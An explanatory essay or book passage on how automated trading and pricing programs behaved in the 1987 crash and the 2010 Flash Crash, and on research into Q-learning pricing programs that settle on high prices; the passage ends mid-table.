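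The timing of the sales didn't fit a spiral. On Monday, portfolio insurers and other hedging institutions sold the most futures between 11 and 11:30 am, about 4,000 contracts, while prices were rising. They sold the fewest between 3 and 3:30 pm, about 1,000 contracts, when the market was plunging. Arbitrage was heavy early in the day but dropped off after 2 pm. On Friday, too, hedgers didn't sell especially heavily in the three half-hours when prices fell most.

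This is good evidence against a loop that ran through arbitrage all day, because prices fell most steeply after arbitrage had mostly stopped, but it is weaker evidence that the insurers didn't make the fall worse. Selling a thousand contracts at 3 pm can push prices down more than selling four thousand at 11 am if buyers have run out of money or become too afraid to buy. The stock exchange's specialists, dealers required to keep trading orderly, began Monday with at most $3 billion to spend. The CFTC's records for the hour between 1 and 2 pm also fit the cascade fairly well. Arbitrage sales were large, hedgers sold at their average rate for the day, and prices fell sharply, although they then partly recovered.

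The staff's second argument was that stale prices had exaggerated the futures discount on Monday morning. They built a substitute index from shares that had traded in at least 90 percent of the day's five-minute intervals. At 10 am, futures were 10 to 12 points below the published index but almost level with the substitute. The shares that were actually trading had already fallen almost as far as futures, so cheap futures hadn't pushed them down that morning. After 1:30 pm, however, futures were also far below the substitute index.

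The third argument was that prices didn't recover. If program selling had pushed shares below their value, prices should have bounced back when the selling stopped. Arbitrage almost disappeared after 19 October, yet the Dow fell 157 points on 26 October, a day with no reported arbitrage, and closed only 55 points above its close on 19 October. By the end of the year it had regained less than a quarter of its October losses. The staff concluded that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth.

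They also pointed to other sellers. In Monday's first half-hour, one mutual fund group sold 17.5 million shares, nearly three times as many as all the arbitrageurs they surveyed combined. Some of the insurers' clients also overrode their programs. One large pension fund ended its insurance program that day, though it later told its manager to continue until half its shares were covered. Another stopped selling futures around noon because the price was too low, even though its model still called for sales. Fund managers told the staff that they would have sold shares directly if there had been no futures to sell.

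### Two sets of figures for the same trades

The two reports give different figures for the size of the programs, but the figures measure different things. The Task Force attributed almost 20 percent of Monday's share sales to programs, while the CFTC put arbitrage at about 6 percent.

| Monday 19 October | Task Force | CFTC |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold in index arbitrage | $1.7 billion, about 8% of dollar volume | 37.5 million shares, 6.2% of share volume |
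| Shares sold in all basket orders | $4 billion, almost 20% | 89.3 million shares, nearly 15% |
| Futures sold by insurers (the CFTC includes other hedgers) | 34,500 contracts, over 40% of volume excluding market makers | 32,700 contracts, 20% of all volume |

In the first two rows, one report gives dollars and the other gives shares. Dividing the dollars by the shares gives about $45 a share in both rows, compared with about $35 for the exchange as a whole. Arbitrageurs and insurers traded the large companies in the main indices, whose shares probably cost more than average, which is enough to explain the gap. The CFTC survey may also have missed some trades, since it covered only 16 firms. In the third row, the quantities nearly match. The percentages differ because market makers, who buy and sell all day to keep the market going, did roughly half of futures trading, and the Task Force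 left them out.

Arbitrage took a larger share of volume on quieter days. The CFTC put it at 13.4 percent on Wednesday, 6.2 percent on Thursday and 11 percent on Friday. It had been about 17 percent during a two-day fall in September 1986, when the worse day's loss was only 4.6 percent, so arbitrage on that scale doesn't cause a crash by itself. The Task Force described arbitrage as the mechanism that passed on other people's selling, not as the sole cause of the crash, and argued that its timing mattered more than its daily total.

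### Falls abroad and later tests

Shares fell all over the world in October 1987, including in countries with little or no portfolio insurance. According to Fortune's summary of a 1988 study by the economist Richard Roll, it was the only month since 1981 in which all of the more than 20 stock markets he examined fell. US shares fell less than those in other countries. Roll found no significant relationship between how far a country's market fell and whether it had index futures or options. He concluded that the crash was mostly each country's normal response to a worldwide market movement.

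Roll's comparison shows that a stock market can crash without portfolio insurers of its own, but it can't rule out an effect from American insurers, because a fall in New York can spread to other markets. Tokyo lost only 2.5 percent before New York opened on Monday, but Tokyo and London both lost close to 15 percent after New York closed. Fortune also objects that Roll doesn't explain why investors worldwide lowered their expectations so suddenly.

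Fortune's review adds several tests, including one by Santoni in 1988 that compared share and futures prices minute by minute on 19 October. In a cascade, price changes in each market should cause changes in the other. Santoni found that changes in futures came before changes in shares, but not the reverse. However, the exchange reported share trades late that day, so a fall in shares that came first could appear in the data after the fall in futures. Fortune accepts the result because nobody has shown that the delays were long enough to reverse it.

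Another test is whether the futures price on Monday was unreasonably low. December futures closed at 201.50 that day. The S&P 500 stood at 249.16 when they expired on 18 December, so the futures price had been 19 percent too low as a forecast. Using daily share price movements from earlier in the year, Fortune calculated that this error was 2.98 standard deviations from zero, which has a probability of about 0.14 percent. Fortune took this to mean that an error that large would occur about once in three years of trading days, which is rare but not rare enough to prove that the market had failed.

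That reading seems generous. Most researchers would treat a result with a probability of 0.14 percent as evidence that the futures were too cheap. But the day wasn't chosen at random, and prices had become far more volatile than in the calmer months used for the calculation, so the true probability was higher. The test suggests overselling but doesn't prove it.

Fortune thought most of the failure was in the stock market itself. The printers that delivered orders to the trading floor fell up to 75 minutes behind, and sellers were filling buy orders placed before the worst of the fall. Published share prices were therefore too high even for shares that were trading, and the futures discount looked larger than it was. Index option prices support this, since they implied a market well below the published index.

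But Fortune didn't accept that news explained the whole crash. By a standard valuation formula, the rise in interest rates from Tuesday to Friday should have lowered shares by about 6.4 percent, but they fell about 10 percent. Company insiders, who presumably knew their firms' prospects, bought unusually heavily in October 1987 and sold unusually little. The figures are monthly, so much of the buying may have come after the crash, but that would mean they thought the new prices were too low. Their buying is hard to reconcile with the CFTC's view that the fall simply reflected a new estimate of value.

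### How modest sales could cause a large fall

Two theories offer nearly the same explanation for how program sales of less than 1 percent of the market could have made the fall much worse. In both, other investors didn't know how much of the selling was mechanical.

The economist Sanford Grossman argued in 1988 that real put options give a warning that portfolio insurance doesn't. If many funds buy put options for protection, the price of the options rises. The higher price shows everyone that a fall would bring heavy selling, so traders can set money aside to buy when it comes, and some funds decide that protection is too expensive. A fund that plans to sell later by formula buys nothing today, so no price reflects its plan and nobody can add up all the plans. According to Carlson, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market's regulator, said that other investors couldn't gauge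 how much the insurers had to sell during the crash, and that this may have made them less willing to buy. Another 1988 study by Grossman, which Fortune describes, found no relationship between the volume of program trading and volatility from day to day in 1987. That doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns sales that funds have planned but not yet made.

Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, built a model in which investors learn from prices. Leland had helped to invent portfolio insurance. Suppose a share falls from 100 to 90. If buyers know that an insurer's formula caused the sale, they still think the share is worth 100 and buy eagerly. If they know that the seller had bad news, they may think it is worth 90 and not buy. If they consider the two equally likely, they value it at 95 and see a discount of 5 instead of 10. A lower price normally attracts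 buyers, but here it also lowers their estimate of the share's value, so the price has to fall further to find a buyer for each sale.

This confusion raises *g* in the formula above. If it is bad enough, there may be a range of prices over which a fall in price reduces the total amount that people want to own. The price can't settle in that range. A small sale at its upper edge makes the price drop straight to the bottom, so Gennotte and Leland find that crashes can happen "even with relatively little hedging". They compare their model to Keynes's beauty contest because investors look to each other's trades for information about value. Brunnermeier and Pedersen, who study how markets run out of buyers, cite the same mechanism as one source of fragility.

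Some traders could sell ahead of the programs without recognising the programs' sales, because they needed to know only that the insurers would sell, not how much. Even the Task Force, with two months and the exchanges' own records, could say only that the models had called for sales of $20 billion to $30 billion. Most investors weren't specialists in portfolio insurance. According to Carlson, many told Robert Shiller, who surveyed investors straight after the crash, that they had reacted more to the fall in prices than to any particular news. They were following something like the insurers' rule without a computer, and their sales also added to the loop gain.

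The theory also weakens the CFTC's argument about recovery. If investors take a low price as a sign of low value, the price may stay low after the mechanical selling stops. But the theory is difficult to test, because it fits both a market that recovers and one that doesn't. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), who measure time by the number of market events instead of by the clock, argued on different grounds that seemingly small imbalances between buying and selling can produce large crashes. If they are right, the modest size of the insurers' sales is not a strong defence.

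### How much the programs added

People could and did override the portfolio insurance models, mutual funds and frightened investors sold for their own reasons, and the worst hour came when arbitrage between the stock and futures markets had largely stopped. Portfolio insurers sold about $6 billion in shares and futures on Monday, October 19, out of roughly $41 billion traded in the two markets. This evidence contradicts the popular story that computers sold to each other until the market collapsed.

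Fairly good evidence supports the weaker claim that portfolio insurance probably made the fall faster and deeper than the news alone would have. Portfolio insurers were the largest identifiable group of sellers in the futures market, and they sold with little regard to price. The sales they still had to make also gave other traders a reason to sell before them and buy back later.

Prices after the crash allow a crude estimate of how much selling in response to falling prices deepened it. The Dow lost 508 points on Monday and ended the year at 1,940, about 200 points above Monday's close. If the roughly 300 points it didn't regain were a response to news, and the rest of the drop came from such selling, the loop gain was about 0.4. This estimate includes selling by people as well as programs. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because two months of other news affected the year-end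 price, and some of the lasting loss may have come from investors who took the crash itself as bad news.

### Who lost

The insured funds shared this loss because so many of them were following similar rules at once. Anyone who sold near Monday's close received 10 to 12 percent less than people who sold an hour earlier or the next morning. The funds that stopped selling partway had bought extra shares, believing they could always sell, and were left with more shares than their plans allowed.

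Investors who had no part in these programs also lost money if they had to sell that afternoon, and those who bought from them gained. The Dow ended 1987 at about the level where it had started, so people who held their shares all year typically came out about even.

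## High-frequency traders and the Flash Crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share indices fell 5 to 6 percent between 2:41 and 2:45:28 pm and regained most of the loss in about 15 minutes. No news explained the fall or the recovery. Hardly anyone had time to overrule their models, as fund managers had been able to do in 1987. At its lowest point, the Dow was down roughly 1,000 points for the day, or 9 to 10 percent. The sudden plunge probably accounted for about 600 of those points, though people often attribute all 1,000 to it.

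*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by CFTC and SEC staff, attributes the crash to one large automated sale of futures in a nervous market and to the way other traders' programs responded. The most active programs belonged to high-frequency traders, firms that buy and sell thousands of times a day but never hold much. Critics have disputed nearly every part of this account, and some of their objections are good.

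### A sale tied to trading volume

A mutual fund company wanted to protect its large portfolio of shares against a further fall. The regulators didn't name the company, but press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed. At 2:32 pm it started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is an electronically traded contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, or about $55,000 at the time. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

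The rule sensibly limits the seller to a small share of trading, which shouldn't move the price much, and slows the program when trading is thin. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, called the orders legitimate and said that this design adapted them to the market's liquidity. But the rule uses volume as a measure of how many people want to buy.

The same company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official report. That sale combined a program with manual trading and took about five hours, while the one on 6 May took about 20 minutes. Market conditions were also much worse on 6 May. Investors feared that a European government would default, and the Dow was already down about 2.5 percent. Orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen from $6 billion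 in the morning to $2.65 billion.

### Why volume overstates demand

Suppose a fund sells 1,000 contracts to a pension fund that keeps them. The exchange records a volume of 1,000. Now suppose the contracts pass through four high-frequency traders, each selling to the next, before the pension fund buys them. The volume is 5,000, but the lasting demand is still 1,000. If the pension fund never buys them, the volume is 4,000 and there is no lasting demand.

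A program that sells a share of the volume responds to these resales as if they were new buyers. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. The program's next sales are then:

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (10,000 + *k* × this minute's sales)

The loop gain is 0.09*k*, because each extra contract sold adds *k* to the volume and the program then sells 9 percent of that.

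| Times each contract changes hands (*k*) | Loop gain | Sales per minute settle at | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1,636 | 47 minutes |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9,000 | 16 minutes |
| 12 | 1.08 | no limit | 11 minutes |

The number of lasting buyers is the same in every row. The figures are invented, but they show how resales alone can shorten a sale from more than an hour to a few minutes. The fund's instructions did not prevent this, because they set no minimum price and did not require the sale to last until the close.

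### From 2:32 to 2:45:28

At first there were enough buyers, including high-frequency traders and longer-term investors. Arbitrageurs passed some of the selling on to the stock market, as they had in 1987. The high-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Then, between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of them, in competition with the fund. Futures fell about 3 percent in those minutes. SPY, which tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share, fell by about as much because arbitrageurs were selling it. Trading volume was rising, so the fund's program sold faster.

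In the most famous part of the crash, the 14 seconds between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts to one another, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. Futures fell another 1.7 percent. By 2:45:28, the fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, but the orders waiting to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $58 million and less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

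Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that arbitrage between the futures and stock markets broke down during the crash, so the fund had to rely on buyers in the futures market alone. They put the breakdown at about 2:44:27, a minute before prices hit bottom. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, suggest a plausible reason. Arbitrageurs normally alternate between buying and selling futures, so their positions stay small. When prices moved only one way, they had to keep buying futures and selling shares until they reached their clearing firms' limits.

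### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this automatically when executing waiting orders would move the price outside a set range, which at the time was six index points in either direction. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no orders could execute. Trading restarted with an auction, like the one at the start of each day. At the pace of the previous 14 seconds, about 20,000 contracts would have traded during the pause.

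Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and futures soon began to recover, followed by SPY. CME Group credits the pause with giving buyers time to return, and the regulators thought much the same. This explanation is reasonable, because programs that react to each new price had none to react to during the pause, but the main evidence for it is the timing of the recovery.

Aldrich and colleagues found that the markets were still not working normally after the pause. Orders for SPY usually respond to a change in the futures price within 7 or 8 milliseconds, but for about eight minutes they did not. The largest gaps between SPY and futures prices also appeared after the pause. At about the same time, reports of some SPY trades, which had been arriving later and later, began to be labeled as late once the delay reached 90 seconds. Aldrich and colleagues offer the preliminary idea that traders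 may have become more willing to buy once they could tell old prices from new ones. The pause may have been needed to give the labels time to appear.

The fund's program kept selling until 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in less than six minutes afterwards, at around 7,000 a minute, while prices were rising. So selling at that speed was not enough to push prices down when buyers were present.

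### Shares at a penny and at $100,000

The trouble in individual shares came slightly later, mostly after futures had started to recover. Many trading firms' systems had shut down automatically because prices had moved so far. Their staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, whether their systems could handle the volume, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades. Cancellations were a serious risk because a firm that bought a share for $1 and resold it for $30 would owe someone a share if the exchange cancelled only the first trade. Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and others stopped buying.

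Firms that usually fill small investors' orders themselves sent many of those orders to the exchanges, where they competed for the few buyers left. Some were stop-loss orders, which are triggered when a share falls to a set price and then sell it at whatever price is available. An investor who set a stop at $36 for a $40 share might have expected to get about $36, but could have received less.

In some shares, the only remaining offers were "stub quotes". Market makers with a duty to quote prices at all times could meet it by offering to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000, prices they never expected anyone to accept. Sell orders now executed at prices as low as a penny, and buy orders at prices as high as $100,000. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000.

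Such trades were rare. Between 2:40 and 3 pm, investors traded about 2 billion shares, more than 98 percent of them within 10 percent of their 2:40 prices.

### What the fastest traders did differently

*The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses the exchange's audit trail, an unusually detailed record of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. It identifies the buyer's and seller's accounts in each trade, and which of them accepted an order that was already waiting. It leaves out orders that never led to a trade, so it can't show who cancelled an offer to buy.

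The audit trail contains over 15,000 accounts, which Kirilenko and colleagues sorted by how they traded.

| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 most active of the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little |
| Market Makers | The other accounts of this kind, about 190 on a typical day |
| Fundamental Buyers and Sellers | Accounts whose net purchases or sales for the day were at least 15 percent of their trading |
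| Small Traders | Accounts that traded fewer than 10 contracts in the day |
| Opportunistic Traders | All the rest, probably including many arbitrageurs |

The study classified Market Makers and High Frequency Traders by their behaviour before 6 May, so an account stayed in its class even if it behaved differently during the crash. It then compared the change in each class's holdings with the change in price, second by second. On the three earlier days, Market Makers tended to buy in the seconds when the price fell, as dealers traditionally do, while High Frequency Traders tended to sell in those seconds and to buy when the price rose. During the crash, the Market Makers' pattern changed, but the High Frequency Traders' pattern showed almost no statistically significant change as prices fell.

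High-frequency traders usually sold as the price fell. This does little harm on an ordinary day because other people soon buy. On 6 May the price kept falling for minutes and buyers became scarcer, so the same behaviour did more damage. The traders reacted to price changes about as they usually did, but each sale moved the price further, so the loop gain described earlier rose.

The study also found that, on the three earlier days, High Frequency Traders made 55 percent of the last 100 sales to waiting buyers at the best available buying price before that price dropped. Their usual share of such sales was 34 percent. The pattern on 6 May was similar. Kirilenko and colleagues think this fits "quote sniping", in which the fastest traders accept slower traders' offers before the slower traders can update them. A sniper needs to predict prices only a second or so ahead, which, as in the guessing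 game, takes no knowledge of what the shares are worth.

High-frequency traders held too few contracts to have caused the whole fall. As prices fell, Fundamental Sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than Fundamental Buyers bought. High Frequency Traders as a group never held more than about 4,000, and Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference. In his lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle concludes that high-frequency traders could neither have caused the crash nor prevented it. He thinks they slowed the fall while they were buying and worsened it when they sold. That seems right, because selling 2,000 contracts has little effect in a market that trades over 2 million a day, but a large effect when buy orders remain for only about 1,000.

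### Objections to the official account

The exchange, CME Group, thought the official account overstated the role of the fund's sale. It pointed out that the fund made less than 5 percent of all sales in the worst three and a half minutes, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. Both figures fit the sequence above, but they don't show that the sale was harmless, because the fund had already used up many of the available buyers before the worst minutes began.

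The 5 percent figure is harder to reconcile with the idea that "hot potato" trading sped up the fund's sale. The program was supposed to sell 9 percent of the volume, so it must have fallen well behind during the plunge, probably because it used the previous minute's volume. The 27,000 contracts traded in the 14-second burst would have added about 2,400 to its sales over the next minute, but most of that minute came after the pause. The burst therefore came too late to speed up the sale much while prices were falling. The rise in volume before 2:45 is more likely to have done so.

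High-frequency traders also didn't account for an unusual share of trading for most of the crash. They made 34 percent of all trades by volume on the three earlier days and 29 percent on 6 May as a whole. Reselling contracts to each other was normal for them, and total volume was high because nearly everyone was trading more. But the regulators' wider point still holds. As the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, explained, the fund needed buyers who would hold its contracts for more than a few seconds, and high volume didn't mean there were enough of them.

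Eric Hunsader, the head of the market data firm Nanex, rejected the official account. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, he blames a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up the buy orders at all ten price levels the exchange displayed. He says the flood of new prices then overwhelmed the systems that process them. Nanex also argued that the fund only placed offers and waited for buyers, which would have put much less pressure on prices. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund's trading records, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which take the best price available.

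Even if Hunsader is right about the 3,000 contracts, he and the regulators agree that a fast trader bought from the fund and quickly sold again into a market with few buyers. They disagree about whether to blame the fund or the trader. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit", because buyers were already scarce when the fund began to sell.

### Navinder Sarao's orders

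In April 2015 the US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he never meant to have filled, in this case large orders to sell E-minis. Many programs use the orders waiting on each side of the market to predict the next price, and a large number of sell orders suggests that the price will fall. If the programs respond by lowering their own prices, the spoofer can buy at a lower price and cancel the false orders. Spoofing is an attack on opponent modelling because the programs base their forecasts on orders that their opponent has faked.

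According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program typically offered 600 contracts for sale at each of four prices, from the fourth-best selling price to the seventh. These 2,400 contracts were close enough to the market price for other programs to detect, but far enough away that nobody was likely to buy them. Experts for the government argued that such imbalances between buy and sell orders had a significant effect on prices.

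Aldrich and colleagues tested the accusation against Sarao using the exchange's records of waiting orders. Sell orders far outnumbered buy orders in the half-hour before the crash, and the excess was at the deeper price levels, as the accusation implied. But several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances and no crash. Over 34 sample days, an extra 2,400 contracts at Sarao's usual levels was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in the next five seconds. Futures fell about 500 basis points in the crash, roughly 37,000 times as much. The effect was statistically significant only when the sample included the day of the crash, which could mean that Sarao was busy on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

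This makes it very unlikely that his orders caused the crash directly, though they may have helped scare off some buyers beforehand. An average over mostly ordinary days can't rule out a larger effect in a market that was already close to breaking, and Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can disprove this. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea didn't establish how much he moved the market that afternoon.

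The futures exchange, CME Group (2015), said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. But the regulators' report began its account with a sale of futures. In its own 2010 statement, the exchange had credited the pause in futures trading with the recovery in shares, which makes little sense if futures weren't helping to drive share prices down.

### Who lost

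The mutual fund company lost money through its own program, which followed its instructions exactly but got worse prices than a slower sale probably would have. Menkveld and Yueshen found that a crash like this can be extremely costly for a large seller. On an order of $4.1 billion, each percentage point lost on the price cost the company about $41 million.

Small investors with stop-loss orders lost in much the same way. A stop-loss order is a simple rule that sells a share once its price falls to a set level, to limit the investor's loss. On 6 May, some of these orders sold sound shares for a fraction of their value, minutes before prices recovered. The buyers gained what the investors lost, unless the exchanges cancelled the trades.

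That evening, the exchanges and Finra, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds, all at prices 60 percent or more away from those at 2:40. Many trades at very poor prices still stood. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $17, for example, did not get it back. The exchanges chose the 60 percent line only after the event, so nobody deciding whether to buy during the crash could have known which trades would be cancelled.

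Knight Capital's failure in August 2012, which people often mention alongside the Flash Crash, was of a different kind. The American trading firm installed new software incorrectly and reactivated old code, which sent out millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The main programs in the Flash Crash, by contrast, appear to have worked as designed.

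## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

In 1987 and 2010, some funds lost money through programs that followed their instructions. Pricing programs can instead benefit the sellers who use them, at buyers' expense. Economists worry most about programs that learn by trial and error, because two of them can settle on high prices even though nobody told them to and they can't communicate. Simulations show this clearly, though researchers disagree about why it happens. There is less evidence from real markets, and competition law mostly doesn't cover such cases because it targets agreements between sellers.

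### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to supply, and 100 people are considering buying one. The figures below follow from the demand formula in the best-known simulation.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit | People who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.30 | $22.30 | 94 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 | 73 |
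| A undercuts B | $1.66 | $1.92 | $41.20 | $20.00 | 84 |

At $1.47 neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone. Any price above that is supracompetitive, meaning higher than sellers competing independently would settle on. A single owner of both products would charge $1.92. At that price 21 people who would have bought at $1.47 go without, and the rest pay 45 cents more.

The high price is fragile because A can make an extra $7.45 by cutting its price to $1.66. But if B responds by charging $1.47 in the next period and A has to follow, A earns $11.45 less than it would have at $1.92. One period of punishment is enough to make the cut unprofitable, as long as A takes the next period's profit into account. Many economists call high prices "collusion" only if they depend on such rewards and punishments. Others use the word for any high prices that learning programs reach without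 being designed to, which explains some of the disagreement below.

### How Q-learning works

In Q-learning, a program learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used this method to set prices in a simulated market with two competing programs. Each program could choose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The situation, or state, was the pair of prices the programs had charged in the previous period, so there were 225 states. Each program kept a table of 3,375 entries, one for each price in each state. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) is the program's estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging price *a* in state *s*.

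After each period, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [profit + δ × best Q in the new state]

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and δ sets how much a dollar in the next period is worth today. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

Suppose both sellers charged $1.92 last time, and A's table has an entry of 650 for charging $1.66 in that state. A tries $1.66 and earns $41.20. But B usually cuts its price in the state that follows, so A's best entry there is only 620. The bracket comes to 41.20 + 0.95 × 620 = 630.20, and the entry for $1.66 falls from 650 to about 647, even though the price cut earned A more than usual that period. Over many repetitions, A's table comes to reflect B's reactions, although A has no model of B and doesn't predict B's next price.

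The program also has to explore, because an entry it never tries keeps its initial value, however wrong. Calvano and colleagues made it pick a random price with probability e^(−β*t*), where *t* is the number of periods so far, and otherwise charge the price with the highest entry. With β at 0.000004, every choice is random at first, about 14 percent are after 500,000 periods, and under 2 percent are after a million.

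### Prices in the simulated market

For each experiment, Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods. They measured profits on a scale from 0 percent (the competitive level) to 100 percent (the monopoly level). The average was between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning and exploration settings. In the main experiment it was 85 percent, which corresponds to about $32 per seller in the table above.

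High prices were harder to maintain with more sellers, but the programs' profit gain was still 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four. In similar early experiments, people rarely managed to keep prices high with three sellers and almost never with four. Random swings in demand reduced the programs' gain only moderately. The gain fell below 60 percent when one seller repeatedly entered and left the market at random.

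To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period after learning had finished, then let both programs carry on. The other program cut its price too. If both had been charging $1.78, for example, the other program's price dropped to about $1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profits by 3 to 4 percent on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

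After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. The further cuts make sense as a punishment, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point would not have made them.

The programs learned very slowly. With mid-range settings, learning took about 850,000 periods, or eight years if the programs changed their prices every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But what a program learned against one rival only partly carried over to another. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

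These results come from a small artificial market, and real firms may never have used programs quite like these. But they show that programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to collude and without communicating. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which compares Q-learning programs with people, also finds that the programs learn to punish departures from the going price. The most successful programs in that study learned to keep their price after a good result and change it after a bad one. Markets that mixed people and programs were less predictable because people responded to the programs in many different ways.

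### Strategy or mistake

High prices could also mean that the programs have failed to learn. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) studied programs that buy and sell a storable good, with batteries as their example. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin argued that this could come from too little exploration rather than clever strategy.

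Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, explain how this can happen even if programs have no memory and so can't punish anyone. Suppose that early on, both programs' tables happen to contain a higher value for a high price than for a low one. Both programs then charge the high price and earn well, which raises that value further. If random exploration fades quickly, neither program tries the low price often enough to learn that it would pay better. They remain stuck at a price that a competent rival could profitably undercut. If exploration continues at a constant rate forever, the programs learn to compete. In simulations where the programs did have a memory, more exploration also reduced cooperation.

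Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, agree that this kind of mistake happens, but attribute it largely to a particular way of exploring. Some researchers set all the entries very high at the start, so that a program tries each price in turn as each one earns less than its entry predicted. In a market where each product cost $1 and buyers would pay up to $2, programs without memory that explored this way got stuck at prices well above cost. Programs that explored at random nearly always settled at about $1.07, the lowest price on their list that made a profit. Short-sighted programs showed the same difference.

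Researchers can separate the two explanations in several ways:

- They can remove the program's memory or its concern for future profits. Punishment can't sustain high prices then, so if prices stay high the cause must be a mistake. In the 2020 simulation, reducing δ from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the profit gain from 85 to 16 percent, not much more than the 12 percent that the limited choice of prices could produce by itself.
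- They can force a price cut and check whether the rival's response makes it unprofitable.
- They can increase exploration and see whether prices fall.
- They can hold one program's strategy fixed and retrain the other against it, as *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes. If the retrained program finds a way to earn more, the original one was missing an opportunity.

By the first two tests, most of the high prices in the 2020 simulation came from strategy. In about half of the sessions, each program was playing its best response to the other, and in the rest they usually came close. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, however, the retrained program exploited its rival, so the result probably depends on how the original programs were trained.

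But the forced-cut test has a weakness. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that raising a price also sets off a price war, and that programs can settle on results worse than competition and punish departures from those too. A human cartel would have no obvious reason to punish a member for charging more. In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues reply that some textbook strategies also punish price rises, but they agree that the finding is puzzling. The finding suggests that the programs learn to punish anything unfamiliar, which preserves whatever prices they have settled on, including high ones.

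Buyers pay the same whether programs keep prices high by strategy or by mistake, but high prices that result from a mistake should not last as long. Abada and colleagues found that a more advanced type of program consistently earned more than Q-learning, so a seller whose program makes this mistake has a reason to upgrade. They add that continuing to use overly simple programs could itself be a sign of collusion. But it isn't clear that better programs would generally lower prices. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick in which programs of a similar advanced type learned genuine collusion, and did so much faster than Q-learning. Abada and colleagues had their programs choose quantities instead of prices, which may explain part of the difference.

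### High prices from speed alone

The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed that prices can also rise without learning or punishment when one seller's program reacts quickly to a slower rival.

Suppose each of two sellers sells 120 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1.5 for every dollar of its rival's price. For simplicity, the product costs nothing to supply. If both sellers set their prices at the same time, they settle on $48. Now suppose one seller changes its price once a week, while the other uses a program that responds immediately with its most profitable price, which is $30 plus 37.5 percent of the slow seller's price. The slow seller no longer gains much by undercutting, because the program will lower its price within minutes. If the slow seller raises its price, the program will raise its own by part of that amount.

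| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | $48.00 | $48.00 | $4,608 | $4,608 |
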